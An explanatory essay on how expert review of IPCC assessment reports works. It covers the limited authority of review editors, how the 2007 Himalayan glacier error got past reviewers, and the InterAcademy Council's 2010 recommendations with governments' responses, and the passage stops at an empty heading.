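# Expert review and review-editor authority in international AI risk reports

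## How does expert review of an assessment report work?

In an assessment report, experts judge the existing research on a question to inform governments. They read what other researchers have published rather than running new experiments, decide how much weight to give each finding, and explain where the evidence is firm and where specialists still disagree. Before publication, other experts comment on the drafts, and in many cases governments do too.

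The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the best-known producer of assessment reports. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded it in 1988, and it now has 195 member states. According to the IPCC (2026), volunteer scientists write a full assessment every five to seven years, split among three Working Groups that cover the physical science, impacts and adaptation, and limiting climate change.

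Two newer bodies do comparable work on artificial intelligence. The International AI Safety Report grew out of the British government's November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Independent experts write it, with comments from senior advisers appointed by the Chair and from an Expert Advisory Panel of nominees from countries and international organisations. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI ("the UN panel") has 40 members. The UN General Assembly created it in 2025 to assess research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI.

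Expert review can change the content of an assessment report but cannot stop its publication. Journal review, to which it is often compared, gives referees more power. An editor sends a manuscript to two or three specialists and can reject it on their advice, so an author who brushes aside their objections may not get published. By the time reviewers see a draft of an IPCC report, governments have agreed its outline, its budget and usually its date. The finished report still needs governments' acceptance, which they could in principle refuse, but reviewers have no vote in that decision. The value of review therefore depends on what happens to each comment between submission and publication.

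### The roles and the drafts

The IPCC (2018) sets out its rules in Appendix A to the Principles Governing IPCC Work, and Annex 1 to that appendix lists the tasks of each role. Member governments adopted the text in 1999 and last amended it in October 2013. A report begins with a scoping meeting that drafts an outline. The Panel, the assembly of member governments, then decides whether to go ahead and on what schedule. Each Working Group has a Bureau of elected officers, led by two Co-Chairs, which then picks the people who will work on the report, mostly from lists that governments and accredited observer organisations send in.

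| Role | Who chooses them | Must | May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating lead author | Working Group Bureau | Bring a major section, in practice a chapter, to a high standard and on time | Call a wider meeting with reviewers on disputed points, if time and money allow |
| Lead author | Working Group Bureau | Write part of a chapter from the literature; take account of comments; record valid views that do not fit the consensus | Enlist contributing authors and meet them to discuss comments |
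| Contributing author | Lead authors, or nobody: unprompted offers are welcome | Support the material with references as far as possible | Supply text, graphs or data, which lead authors can edit or merge |
| Expert reviewer | Themselves, by registering | Comment on accuracy, completeness and balance | Cover one paragraph or the whole report |
| Review editor | Working Group Bureau | Check that authors deal properly with comments; report in writing to governments | Sit on the Bureau at the same time |
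| Government focal point | Each government | Arrange a single combined set of government comments | Pass on names of possible authors and review editors |

The first version is the zero order draft, which outsiders never see. *IPCC First Order Draft* (Davies, 2026) gives a lead author's account of the one for Working Group I's current report. The team outlined its chapter in bullet points during a week in Paris in December 2025 and filled in the outline over the following weeks. The report's other authors and a few former ones then commented on it informally, looking for gaps and duplication. The next version, the first order draft, goes out to experts. The revised second order draft goes to experts and governments together, and only governments comment on the final draft.

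### Getting a comment in

Suppose a drainage engineer suspects that the IPCC's forthcoming report on cities will overstate how often a certain kind of flood defence fails, and knows of two published studies that found lower failure rates. The engineer needs to see the draft before objecting, but the IPCC treats its drafts as confidential until governments accept the report.

The *Quick guide* (2025) from the InterAcademy Partnership (IAP), a network of science academies, explains how to register as a reviewer of the cities report. The engineer fills in a form on the IPCC's website, declares an area of expertise, ticks the chapters of interest and accepts a confidentiality agreement. The Technical Support Unit, the small staff that serves a Working Group, approves the form and sends a login. Reviewers, unlike authors, don't need a nomination, and the unit generally admits anyone who can show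 relevant qualifications. Practitioners and early-career researchers are welcome, and the work is unpaid.

The open door brings in many people whom a journal editor would never think of asking. It also leaves the make-up of the pool partly to chance. Under Appendix A the Bureaux must seek reviewers with a range of views and from all regions, but they can only invite; the final mix depends on who has a free week and reads English well. (Comments must be in English.)

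Under Appendix A, the engineer then normally has eight weeks to comment, and at least six, unless the Panel decides otherwise. The IPCC's *WGI First Order Draft Mini Guide for the Expert Reviewers* (2026), which covers the Working Group I report now in preparation, describes the comments that are useful to authors. These point out gaps or imbalance, name missing papers with full citations, or propose new wording with evidence behind it. The IPCC also wants reviewers to check whether the chapter supports the findings in its executive summary, and whether phrases such as "high confidence", which have set meanings in IPCC reports, match the evidence. Authors easily get both wrong in their own text. Reviewers don't need to correct spelling, because copy-editors do that later.

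The authors may not go beyond the outline that governments approved, so expert review is too late to object that the report addresses the wrong questions or omits a subject that belongs in it. The engineer's complaint falls within the outline and goes through the Working Group's Co-Chairs to the chapter's lead authors.

### What the authors owe the reviewer

In the mini guide, the IPCC promises reviewers that "every comment receives a response." This is a duty to answer, a rule that authors must reply in writing to a stated class of comments, which here is all comments. After publication, the IPCC posts the drafts, the comments and the replies on its website. The response record is the list that shows each comment beside the authors' reply, and it names the reviewer who made each comment.

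The promise to answer every comment is firmer in the guide than in the governing rules. Appendix A does not explicitly require authors to reply to each comment. Lead authors must "take account of" expert and government comments when they revise, and the IPCC undertakes to publish "the author responses to those comments", which implies that there will be responses. In practice the difference may matter little, because an unanswered comment looks bad when everyone knows the list will go online. But a working group that answered only the serious comments would be breaking a promise to its reviewers more than a rule set by governments.

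The lead authors must reply to the engineer's comment, but they don't have to change the text. They can add the two studies and soften the sentence, or they can answer that the studies cover too few cities to matter and leave the text as it is.

Reviewers are further limited by when they can see the authors' replies. During review, they can ask to see other reviewers' comments, but they have no right to see the replies until the Panel has accepted the report. The engineer can check the second order draft to see whether the sentence has changed, which IAP gives as a reason to comment on the first draft. If it hasn't changed, the engineer can object again, but has no right at that stage to read why the authors rejected the first comment, so someone else has to judge whether the refusal was reasonable.

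### The review editor

Each chapter normally has two to four review editors, who do not write it. Annex 1 gives them four functions. They help the Bureau find reviewers, "ensure" that every "substantive" comment from experts and governments gets "appropriate consideration", give lead authors advice on contentious issues, and see to it that the report adequately reflects "genuine controversies".

The commentary below those functions adds more duties. Review editors attend the meetings where writing teams go through the results of the two rounds. They "will need to ensure" that an annex to the report describes any significant remaining differences of scientific opinion. They "must submit a written report" to the governments' session, and the IPCC may ask them to attend and explain what they found. Their job description uses the word "must" only for this written report. Elsewhere in Appendix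 A, lead authors prepare the final draft "in consultation with" review editors. Under Annex 2, review editors also give guidance on using sources that have not been peer-reviewed, such as industry or government reports.

The word "ensure" suggests more power than Annex 1 gives review editors. A review editor who thinks the authors have not answered a reviewer properly can tell them so in person and repeat the criticism in the report to governments. Annex 1 gives the editor no power to demand a better reply, hold back a chapter or change its text, and it leaves the lead authors responsible for the final version. Nor does it make publication depend on a favourable report from the review editor, so the report is not a sign-off, meaning a formal statement, required before publication, that the review was properly completed.

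Two qualifiers also narrow the review editors' job. Review editors are responsible for "substantive" comments, a term Annex 1 does not define, while the duty to answer covers every comment. "Appropriate consideration" concerns how the authors handled an objection, so they can meet that standard and still be wrong about the science.

A chapter's review editors should normally include one independent expert and one member of the Working Group Bureau, which also chose the authors. A Bureau member presumably has more standing than an outsider to press a stubborn chapter team, but may also have more reason to want the report finished on schedule. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council (IAC), a body of national science academies, found that review editors were not making full use of their authority. The IAC had examined the IPCC after an error about Himalayan glaciers.

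### Governments join the review and then take it over

In the second round, governments and experts both have at least eight weeks to comment. Each government is supposed to send one integrated set of comments through its focal point, often after several ministries have argued over it. Reviewers also see the summary for policymakers for the first time in this round. The Co-Chairs are responsible for drafting this short document, which sits at the front of the report and which most officials will read instead of the chapters.

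Formally, the engineer and a government have equal standing at this stage. Authors must take account of both, and the review editor's duty covers "expert and government" comments. But IAP warns that by the second draft it is much harder for authors to fit suggestions in, so everyone's comments are less likely to succeed.

Then the experts drop out. The authors revise once more, and the final draft goes to governments for written comments on the summary. After that the governments meet. For the endorsement of its texts the IPCC defines three words, which are easy to confuse:

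- *Approval* means that governments have discussed and agreed the text in detail, line by line. It applies to summaries for policymakers.
- *Adoption* means endorsement section by section. It applies mainly to the longer part of the Synthesis Report, which draws the Working Group volumes together at the end of a cycle.
- *Acceptance* means that governments have not gone through the text line by line but hold that it gives a "comprehensive, objective and balanced view". It applies to the chapters.

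The chapters even carry a label to this effect on the cover: accepted by the Working Group "but not approved in detail".

Governments decide on each sentence of the summary in a line-by-line session. The coordinating lead authors attend to keep the summary true to the chapters, and review editors may help finalise it. Once a Working Group has approved its summary, the full Panel cannot change it; the Panel can only note substantial disagreements and accept it. The summary is supposed to follow from the chapters, but after acceptance a chapter may be changed only to keep it consistent with the summary, apart from small editorial corrections. The lead authors must list these consistency changes in writing.

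If the engineer's point concerned a detail in a chapter, the lead authors decided what to do with it, while a review editor observed. If the disputed sentence had reached the summary, any of 195 governments could have reopened it at the final session for any reason, but the engineer could not have. If the objection had real scientific support and the lead authors still disagreed with it, the rules provide two places for it. Lead authors must record in the chapter any valid views that they cannot reconcile with the consensus, and review editors are meant to secure an annex on remaining differences. If the objection appears in neither place, anyone can still read the response record once the report is published.

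### How many comments there are

Review rules written with a single careful comment in mind have to work for tens of thousands. Working Group II's 2007 report, which contained the glacier error, received 37,078 comments over two rounds of review. Experts submitted 22,205 comments on the first order draft. On the second, experts submitted 10,826 and governments 4,047. The second round therefore produced about a third fewer comments than the first, even with governments taking part.

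The number of comments had grown a lot by the sixth assessment, which the IPCC finished in 2023. The IPCC reports 78,007 expert and government comments for Working Group I, 62,418 for Working Group II and 59,212 for Working Group III, nearly 200,000 in all. The Working Group II total is about two-thirds higher than in 2007, but the comparison is rough because the later total may include the last government round.

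The total number of comments is a poor measure of how thoroughly a report was reviewed, though the IPCC's press releases tend to present a large total as a sign of thorough scrutiny. The total counts punctuation fixes together with objections that would overturn a finding, and it doesn't show how evenly the comments were spread across the report. If no qualified reviewer read a paragraph, its errors are as likely to be missed in a report with 60,000 comments as in one with 600. Appendix A asks the Co-Chairs to aim for "complete coverage of all content", which is the right aim but hard to meet with volunteers who choose their own chapters.

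### The reviews of 2025 and 2026

The special report on climate change and cities illustrates the whole review process and has nearly completed it. A British government notice, *IPCC Special Report on Climate Change and Cities Second Order Draft* (2026), records that the three Bureaux chose the authors and review editors together in December 2024. The first order draft was open to experts for eight weeks, from 17 October to 12 December 2025. The IPCC announced in May 2026 that 1,365 registered reviewers had submitted more than 32,000 comments, which is more first-draft comments than the entire Working Group II volume of 2007 received.

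A month after the round closed, more than 100 scientists from 56 countries met in Oslo for five days, according to the IPCC's *Third Lead Author Meeting for the Special Report on Climate Change* (2026). The city network ICLEI reported in *Experts and practitioners invited to review latest draft of IPCC's Special Report* (2026) that authors and review editors worked through the comments there. The second order draft came out on 8 May 2026, less than five months after the first round ended.

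Divided among a hundred or so people, 32,000 comments come to roughly 300 each, and every one needs a written reply from a volunteer who is also rewriting the text. The review editors have a heavier load. The report has five chapters, so each team of two to four editors has well over 6,000 comments to cover on average. No one can weigh 6,000 replies carefully in a few months alongside a university job, so review editors have to sample the replies or look for the disputes that seem to matter. They can miss an objection simply because it looks minor.

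The second round, for governments and experts together, also lasted eight weeks, from 8 May to 3 July 2026. Its reviewers had narrower instructions. The British notice, *IPCC Special Report on Climate Change and Cities Second Order Draft*, asked them, among other things, to look for ways to shorten the text and to ensure that any change they proposed to the summary agreed with the chapters and included a cross-reference. The final draft, the governments' written comments on the summary and the approval session are still to come. The IPCC has scheduled publication for March 2027.

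Working Group I's part of the seventh assessment is a full stage behind. Registration for its expert review opened on 6 July 2026, and the first order draft was open for comment from 10 August to 2 October, a few days less than the normal eight weeks but more than the minimum of six. On the opening day the IPCC (2026) wrote to governments to say that they could read the draft, in confidence and for information only. Officials who wanted to comment had to register as experts, like everybody else. The IPCC had also written directly to everyone who had been nominated for the report but whom the Bureau had not chosen as an author or review editor. That is a sensible list to invite from, since it includes specialists who are qualified to write the chapters but have no stake in defending them. The IPCC publishes the number of registered reviewers by country and region, so outsiders can check whether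 the pool leans towards a few rich countries.

In June, before the review opened, Davies expected thousands of comments, which the authors would deal with at their third meeting in November. Her section alone cites hundreds of papers, and writing it took all her working time from April to June, during a research sabbatical. She thanks the reviewers in advance and credits them, along with the scientists whose papers the report cites, with giving the report its weight. Some authors probably welcome correction less than she does, but most chapter teams want good comments. The duty to answer comments exists for the times when a team does not want them.

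It is now unclear when the second round for this report will lead to an approved text. Governments failed at six meetings in a row to agree on a timetable for the three main volumes of the seventh assessment. They disagree over whether all three should be ready for the next "global stocktake", the UN's periodic check on climate action, which ends in 2028. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reported that on 4 December 2026 they agreed a budget for 2027 and put the timetable off again, to a meeting in Singapore in March. The IPCC said that work on all its planned reports could continue. Robert Vautard, one of Working Group I's two Co-Chairs, called that announcement "optimistic" and even "misleading", saying the work could go on "but under very difficult conditions".

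## Why did review not stop the Himalayan glacier error?

Working Group II's chapters already had review editors when it published its false claim about Himalayan glaciers in 2007. The IPCC had added the role to its rules in 1999, after a public dispute over how one author had revised a chapter without an outside check.

### The quarrel over chapter 8

In Chapter 8 of Working Group I's 1995 report, Ben Santer's writing team concluded that the "balance of evidence" pointed to a discernible human influence on the climate. *The 1995 IPCC Report* (Edwards and Schneider, 1997) describes how delegates from 96 governments met in Madrid in November 1995, where several of them, mostly from oil-exporting or poorer countries, objected to the chapter. Kenya's delegate moved to drop it. A small group of delegates and authors spent most of a day rewording it, after which the Kenyan delegate spoke in its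 favour and the Working Group accepted it.

Santer revised the chapter again in early December. Some changes answered points from reviewers and delegates. He also cut a concluding summary because no other chapter had one. The Working Group's co-chair, Sir John Houghton, had authorised the changes, but nobody reviewed the new version before the full Panel accepted the whole report later that month.

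In June 1996 the physicist Frederick Seitz wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that changes to an IPCC chapter were the most disturbing corruption of peer review he had ever witnessed. The Global Climate Coalition, an energy industry lobby group, was already making the same charge. Seitz quoted sentences that doubted human influence on the climate and were missing from the published chapter. Santer and some 40 colleagues replied that IPCC rules required the changes, since authors must respond to comments.

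Edwards and Schneider rejected the accusation of fraud but didn't fully accept Santer's defence. They found that the IPCC's 1993 rules "neither allow nor prohibit" changes to a chapter after governments have accepted it, and don't define what it means to take comments into account. Schneider was hardly neutral, since he had helped reword the chapter in Madrid and had signed Santer's letter, which makes the admission about the rules more believable.

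The two wanted clearer rules, but they did not propose review editors. The link between the quarrel and the new role comes from later accounts. Edwards, in *Peer Review* (2022), writes that the IPCC revised its rules in 1999 and added the review editor as a result of the episode. Beck and Siebenhüner, in *Learning*, a chapter of the same book, also treat the 1999 revision as a response to the attack, and as a turn from scientific custom towards legal procedure. The two accounts are not independent, because Edwards draws on Siebenhüner's earlier research, but the dates are consistent with this link. The record of an IPCC Bureau meeting in early 1999 already provides for listing review editors beside the authors at the start of each chapter. Governments adopted the new rules that April in San José, Costa Rica, according to the IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption,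 Approval and Publication* (2008). Robert Watson, then the IPCC's Chair, called this "a major milestone" in a speech to a meeting the next month, archived by the IPCC (1999).

Edwards and Schneider had found that nobody had defined when a chapter was finished, and the new review editor role did not fix that flaw. The present limits on changing a chapter after acceptance address it directly. A review editor in December 1995 could have vouched for Santer by telling governments that the revisions answered real comments. The 1999 rules gave review editors a seat in the authors' meetings and had them report to governments, which suited them to vouch for revisions in this way.

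### What reviewers wrote about 2035

The Asia chapter of Working Group II's 2007 report stated that glaciers in the Himalaya were receding faster than anywhere else, and that at the current rate of warming the likelihood of their disappearing by 2035, "and perhaps sooner", was very high. The next sentence stated that the glaciers' total area would likely shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. The chapter cited a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF that had not been peer reviewed.

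The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) examines the drafts and the record of review responses for this passage. Six experts reviewed the section in the first draft, and none made a critical comment. Experts made twelve comments on the section in the second draft. The report reproduces four of these and one from the Indian government on the draft summary for policymakers, each with the writing team's response.

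| Comment | Who made it | Objection | Writing team's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| E10-466 | David Saltz, Ben Gurion University | "100,000? You just said it will disappear." | "Missed to clarify this one" |
| E10-468 | Hayley Fowler, Newcastle University | May not be true of the very large Karakoram glaciers in the west, which seem to be expanding; names several papers | Could not get hold of the papers; "will consider in the final version" |
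| E10-471 | Clair Hanson, IPCC Technical Support Unit | Only three references in six pages | "More references added" |
| E10-472 | Clair Hanson | Only one reference in the whole section | "More references added" |
| GSPM-643 | Government of India | "Very drastic conclusion"; give a supporting reference or delete it | Boxes gone from the summary; statements reworded and cut to 8–10 lines per sector or region |

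Saltz had noticed that glaciers can't vanish by 2035 and also cover 100,000 square kilometres in that year. Spotting this required no knowledge of glaciers. The writing team conceded the point in its note, but the contradiction still went into print. In the two versions of the sentence that the InterAcademy Council quotes, "will shrink" in the draft became "will likely shrink" in the published report. Somebody seems to have hedged the sentence and either missed the contradiction or left it in.

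Fowler gave the authors more evidence by citing specific papers. In one, Hewitt reported in 2005 that glaciers in the central Karakoram had started expanding in the late 1990s after decades of decline. In another, which was still in press, Fowler and Archer linked the growth to cooler summers and contrasted it with the retreat of glaciers in the eastern Himalaya. The IAC's committee looked up both papers and judged that, at the very least, they treated the disappearance of the glaciers more cautiously than the chapter did. The authors could presumably have got the unpublished paper by asking Fowler. They promised to consider the papers in the final version, which put the question off until experts had no further review round in which to object.

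None of the five comments said that the date was wrong. The authors could have fixed the contradiction Saltz pointed out by dropping the word "disappearing" and still forecast the loss of four-fifths of the ice in under thirty years. They could also have accepted everything Fowler wrote, made an exception of the Karakoram, and kept 2035 for the rest of the range. To test the date, someone would have had to open the WWF report and check what the date was based on.

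Hanson and the Indian government came closest to asking for that, since both wanted evidence. The authors did little more than meet the wording of the two requests. They added references for Hanson, but the published sentences on 2035 still relied on WWF. India had commented on the summary, so the authors made their cuts there. Nothing in their note suggests that anyone reconsidered the chapter in light of India's doubt, and the claim stayed in the chapter.

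### Reviewers, authors and editors

The IAC lists two failures, one by the authors and one by the review editors. It doesn't count the six first-round reviewers missing the error as a failure, reasoning that any review will miss a few errors. That is fair to the volunteers, but their silence mattered because an objection in the first round would have left time to check the authors' response in the second draft.

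Part of the reason may be that reviewers tire. *Enhancing the review process in global environmental assessments* (Palutikof, Boulter and colleagues, 2022) counted where the comments fell in every chapter of this Working Group II volume and the next one. On average, 35% of comments concerned the first quarter of a chapter and only 18% the last, and the decline persisted with executive summaries excluded. In a sample of chapters, some of the least-reviewed pages held boxes or case studies on a single place within a regional chapter. The passage on Himalayan ice, in a chapter about the whole of Asia, is similar. The Asia chapter's first draft also drew fewer comments than most, with 882 against 1,376 for Australia and New Zealand.

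Six people reviewed the section, so a shortage of reviewers can't be the whole explanation. They may have been the wrong reviewers, since the study of ice belongs to Working Group I and this claim was in Working Group II's volume on impacts. The IAC suggested that the best reviewers for some passages are authors of other chapters or of other Working Groups' reports, and that the IPCC should seek them out.

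The authors' failure is the plainest of the three because they recorded it themselves. It also gives reason not to put much faith in a duty to answer comments. All five comments got a written response, including "Missed to clarify this one," which counts as an answer on a literal reading.

The authors also had a duty that didn't depend on reviewers. The IPCC's rules on unpublished and unreviewed sources required chapter teams to judge the quality and validity of each such source before using it, and the IAC concluded that the team responsible for the glacier error had not done enough to evaluate its source. The rules also required a label on these sources in the reference lists, but the IAC's committee found few labels when it searched the 2007 volumes.

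The case against the review editors relies more on inference. According to the IAC, they failed to ensure that the authors dealt adequately with the comments, and failed to get the disagreement Fowler had raised into the text. However, its case study gives only the authors' notes. It doesn't record whether the chapter's review editors read those notes, raised them with the authors or mentioned them to governments. The published error proves that the oversight didn't work, but other evidence is needed to explain why.

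### What the IAC concluded and proposed

The economist Harold Shapiro chaired the twelve-member committee, which had about four months to do its work. More than 400 people sent it written answers or spoke to it, including IPCC leaders, government representatives and critics of the IPCC. The InterAcademy Council calls the need to strengthen the authority of review editors "a near-universal observation" among these people. It found that, when the schedule for revisions is tight, authors do not always revise the text adequately and review editors do not always make them explain why they have rejected a comment.

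The IAC also saw a problem in who appoints the review editors. The co-chairs of a Working Group are responsible for producing its report, and they also select the people who check how its authors handle review. The IAC argued that giving editors more authority would not make the review independent unless the editors were chosen by, and answered to, a person or group with no part in writing the report. It did not recommend this change because it wasn't clear which scientific body had the standing and capacity for such a large job. It offered two options, either a small group of experts under a new executive committee, similar to an arrangement at the US National Research Council, or an outside international scientific body.

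The IAC's own report went through a stricter check than the IPCC's chapters do. Two review monitors had to establish that the committee had carefully considered every comment on its draft, in effect signing off on the review, and the IAC's board approved publication only once the review was satisfactorily complete.

For the IPCC it made two formal recommendations about how authors handle comments. The IPCC should "encourage Review Editors to fully exercise their authority", so that authors consider comments adequately and the report reflects genuine controversies. And it should replace the uniform treatment of comments with a more selective one:

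1. Shortly after the comments arrive, the review editors write a summary of the most significant issues.
2. The authors give a detailed written response to each of those issues.
3. They give abbreviated responses to all other comments that are not editorial.
4. They give no written response to editorial comments.

Authors had to document a response to each of the 90,000 comments on the 2007 assessment, and the IAC wanted them to be able to focus on what mattered. It also wanted clearer guidance for review editors and some staff to help them.

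Under this scheme, a busy review editor could easily have left Saltz's glacier comment off the list of significant issues, because it is seven words long and reads like a copy-editor's query. An author who took it for an editorial comment would not have had to reply. Fowler's comment had a better chance of making the list, since it named papers that went against a finding. India's probably had the best chance, because it came from a government and called the conclusion drastic, but it was about a different part of the report.

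The scheme might also have helped by giving a review editor, who would have had to write a summary, a reason to group the five comments. The authors seem to have gone through them row by row. Anyone who sees them together, as the IAC's committee did, can tell that the passage has problems: one reader thinks it contradicts itself, another knows of contrary evidence, and two more can't find the sources.

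### Powers, effort or time?

The people who gave evidence wanted review editors to have more authority, but the IAC recommended that editors make full use of the authority they had. These proposals imply different diagnoses, and the IAC explains little about why it moved from one to the other.

The glacier comments fit the IAC's account better. Nothing in the writing team's notes suggests that the authors were defending the claim. They overlooked one comment and put off another. A review editor could have asked, without any special power, whether the ice would be gone by 2035 or would cover 100,000 square kilometres, and could have asked a month later whether anyone had found Fowler's papers. The 1999 rules already placed review editors in the meetings where such questions would come up.

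Giving review editors more power would matter where authors refuse to change a draft. *Submission to the Inter-Academy Council Independent Review of the Policies and Procedures* (McKitrick, 2010) describes such a dispute. McKitrick, an economist and a severe critic of the IPCC, was an expert reviewer for Working Group I's 2007 volume. He objected that the chapter on observed temperatures left out published studies, some of them his own, finding that urban growth and land-use changes had distorted the temperature record. By his account, the second draft still omitted them, and after the review closed the authors added a paragraph dismissing the findings as statistically insignificant, which no outside reviewer saw before publication. McKitrick adds that the review process resolved none of his scientific disagreements, and that the annexes the rules call for in such cases never appeared.

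McKitrick is a party to this dispute, so his submission can't settle whether the authors were right about the studies, but it is more useful as evidence of what review editors could do. He quotes a 2008 email from Susan Solomon, a co-chair of Working Group I, to a review editor who was facing questions from a member of the public. She wrote that review editors "do not determine the content of the chapters", which is a fair summary of the rules. McKitrick's complaint also resembles the one Seitz made in 1996, that authors rewrote a chapter after the reviewers had finished reading it. If his account is right, eight years of having review editors had not ended this practice.

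Lack of time is harder to rule out as a cause. The Asia chapter's second draft drew 671 comments from experts and governments. At five minutes for each comment and its reply, one person would need about 56 hours to check them all. That is a lot to ask of a volunteer but not unreasonable, and a chapter normally had two review editors to share the work. But review editors can't start checking until the authors have written their replies, and by then the authors are also trying to finish the chapter.

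Edwards, a lead author in the sixth assessment, describes the same strain first-hand. His chapter had three review editors, one "exceptionally diligent" and the other two less so. He doesn't much blame those two, since the chapter's 100,000 words and thousands of comments overwhelmed its authors as well. This is one author's impression of one chapter, long after the glacier error. But all three editors had the same powers and the same draft, so the difference between them must have come from how hard they worked or how much time they could spare.

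The glacier error most likely survived review because the review editors did not use the powers they had, perhaps for lack of time. The rules also contributed, since nobody had to confirm before publication that the authors had looked at Fowler's papers as promised.

### How much one case can show

The IAC chose this passage because it was perhaps the most talked-about error in the 2007 assessment. The case shows that a false claim can get through two rounds of review even when reviewers have filed good objections. One case can't establish how often that happens, and the IAC doesn't estimate how many other comments got equally thin replies. Successful oversight is also hard to count, because when an editor persuades authors to drop a bad sentence, the error never appears in the published report.

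The IAC says that it could trace the glacier error only because the IPCC had kept the review comments and the authors' replies. Those records would also allow a proper count of how authors responded to comments. Palutikof and colleagues, who analysed thousands of comments from this assessment and the next, write that their work is not a study of authors' responses and that one is still needed.

The IAC judged the overall structure of the IPCC's process to be sound, but said significant improvements were both possible and necessary. Its task did not include checking the science, but it noted that the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency had searched the Working Group II volume for errors and found the key conclusions unaffected. Later writers disagree about how severe the IAC was. Edwards stresses the word "sound", while Beck and Siebenhüner write that the IAC found the Panel no longer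 able to cope and in need of fundamental change. The text gives some support to both readings. The IAC was more critical of the IPCC's management, which had hardly changed since the first assessment, although the number of authors had tripled and the reports had grown to four times the length.

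## What did the IPCC change after 2010, and did it help?

The IAC released its report on 30 August 2010, and governments met to consider it in Busan, South Korea, on 11 October. By then the IPCC's leaders had written a reply and 23 governments had sent comments, nearly all welcoming. For its fifth assessment, finished in 2014, the IPCC appointed more review editors, gave them more training and had them start earlier. It gave them no new power over authors, and it kept promising reviewers an answer to every comment.

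### Long answers for the comments that matter

The IAC wanted authors to reply in detail only to the issues that review editors had identified in a written summary, and not to reply to editorial comments at all. In *Comments on the Report on Climate Change Assessments* (2010), the IPCC's Chair, Vice-Chairs, Co-Chairs and senior staff wrote that the procedures required authors to address all comments in writing, a firmer reading than the present text of Appendix A supports. They warned that an extra written step would affect the timing of the review periods and add to the editors' workload. In its note for the session (IPCC, 2010), the secretariat left governments to decide whether the proposal called for more guidance to the Co-Chairs or an amendment to Appendix A.

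The IPCC's *Compilation of comments received from Governments* (2010) collects the views of 18 governments, and the IPCC added five more a week later. Norway fully supported the scheme and thought the IPCC could use it in the fifth assessment. France liked it but wanted a detailed study first. Germany hoped it would reduce the authors' work by having review editors and support staff separate out the editorial comments and flag the important ones. Japan doubted that authors and editors who were already overworked could take on the changes soon, and suggested starting with the summaries. New Zealand accepted a more targeted process but agreed to the detailed written replies only "in principle", because they might be impractical unless authors' other work was reduced. The United States was still deciding.

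Switzerland raised the most serious objection in the compilation. The Swiss government wrote that deciding which comments are editorial is often difficult and can be controversial. It gave the example of a reviewer who, it said, had asked the authors to delete the Himalayan passage from the first draft, a request they had treated as an irrelevant editorial comment. The Swiss cited two comments by number. Their account is hard to reconcile with the IAC's finding that none of the six experts who reviewed the section in the first draft made a critical comment. Perhaps the IAC's committee also considered the request editorial. If the Swiss read the record correctly, the IAC's scheme would have excused the authors from answering the one comment that could have removed the error.

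Several governments wanted the responses to review comments shared sooner. The Czech Republic proposed a public website with the editors' summaries, the non-editorial comments and the authors' responses. Germany suggested publishing comments and responses, possibly without names, shortly after each authors' meeting. New Zealand's comments contain a similar proposal, meant to help reviewers and governments write better comments in the next round. Sweden wanted reviewers to get the editors' summaries after each round and have a quick way to reply.

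### Encouragement or power?

The IAC's other formal recommendation on comments, to encourage review editors to fully exercise their authority, was more popular, partly because governments could interpret it in different ways. In the IPCC compilation, the United States called it one of the report's most important recommendations for reducing errors. It also said that following the existing procedures more carefully would have prevented the worst mistakes, and noted that lead authors remained responsible for the final text. China thought stronger review editors would be easy to accept because the IPCC would not need to make major changes to how it worked. It added that no reform should prevent the IPCC from finishing the fifth assessment by the end of 2014.

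Other governments thought encouragement was not enough. Switzerland also wanted clear rules and asked for "some more power to actually intervene". It proposed that editors check who was taking part in a review round and suggest further reviewers, discuss with the coordinating lead authors how to sort the comments, advise at author meetings, and discuss whether the planned revisions were appropriate. These powers were mild, because an author could still refuse to change anything. Malaysia also asked for clear rules, but its wording was so close to Switzerland's that the two shouldn't count as independent opinions.

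In later comments published by the IPCC, Belgium called for review editors to have a larger role with defined tasks. It pointed out that someone would have to pay for editors who joined at the very start of an assessment and spent much more time reviewing. Finland proposed assistant review editors. The British government was closer to the American view and saw value in simply applying the existing guidelines properly.

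Sweden went further than any of these and raised, as possibilities, both of the IAC's options for making review editors independent of the people producing the report. In response to this recommendation, the IPCC's leaders wrote that careful selection of "top individuals" and more training had already strengthened the role, but they did not discuss independence.

Two related recommendations called for things the IPCC believed it was already doing. One was that lead authors should document the range of scientific views they had considered, and that review editors should check that alternative views had received a fair hearing. The IPCC's leaders replied that the procedures clearly required this. Sweden thought it "should go without saying", and Switzerland asked what an "alternative view" could be if the assessment was supposed to consider every scientific view.

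The other was that governments should comment in writing on the summary for policymakers before the session that approves it, which they already did. The IAC had also suggested limiting discussion at the session to the points governments had submitted, but Germany and Spain refused to give up the right to raise new ones there.

### What the Panel decided

According to an IPCC background paper (2026), contact groups (informal negotiating groups open to governments) met over three days in Busan. The Panel then decided to implement some of the recommendations and set up four task groups, including one on procedures, to work on the rest. In Abu Dhabi in May 2011, it extended the mandates of three of the groups. It adopted a revised Appendix A, with its annexes, in Kampala that November. In June 2012, it added an invitation to observer organisations to encourage experts to take part in the second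 review round.

The results for review are easiest to see by setting the 2010 proposals beside the rules and practice of today.

| Proposal in 2010 | Position today |
|---|---|
| Review editors write a summary of the most significant issues | Not adopted as a duty in Appendix A |
| Authors give no written reply to editorial comments | Not adopted; the IPCC promises a response to every comment |
| Review editors fully exercise their authority | Accepted, through training and guidance; the editors' functions are unchanged |
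| Someone outside the writing of the report chooses the review editors | Not adopted; the Working Group Bureau still chooses them |
| Reviewers see the authors' replies between rounds | Not adopted; the IPCC publishes the replies after it accepts the report |
| Governments comment in writing on the summary before approval | Accepted; they were already doing so |

Little changed for review editors, and the clearest evidence is in the American comments in the compilation. They quote the editor's job description from the rules in force in 2010, including the duty to "ensure" that substantive comments get "appropriate consideration". Annex 1 still contains the same phrases. The Panel revised other parts of the appendix but left the description of the editor's functions as it was.

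Belgium, Britain and the United States had insisted that nobody from the IPCC's leadership should chair the talks on the IAC report, to avoid even the appearance of a conflict of interest. The same reasoning would have kept Working Group Bureaux from choosing the people who check their authors' work, but none of the three governments drew that conclusion in its comments on review editors.

### The guidance for review editors

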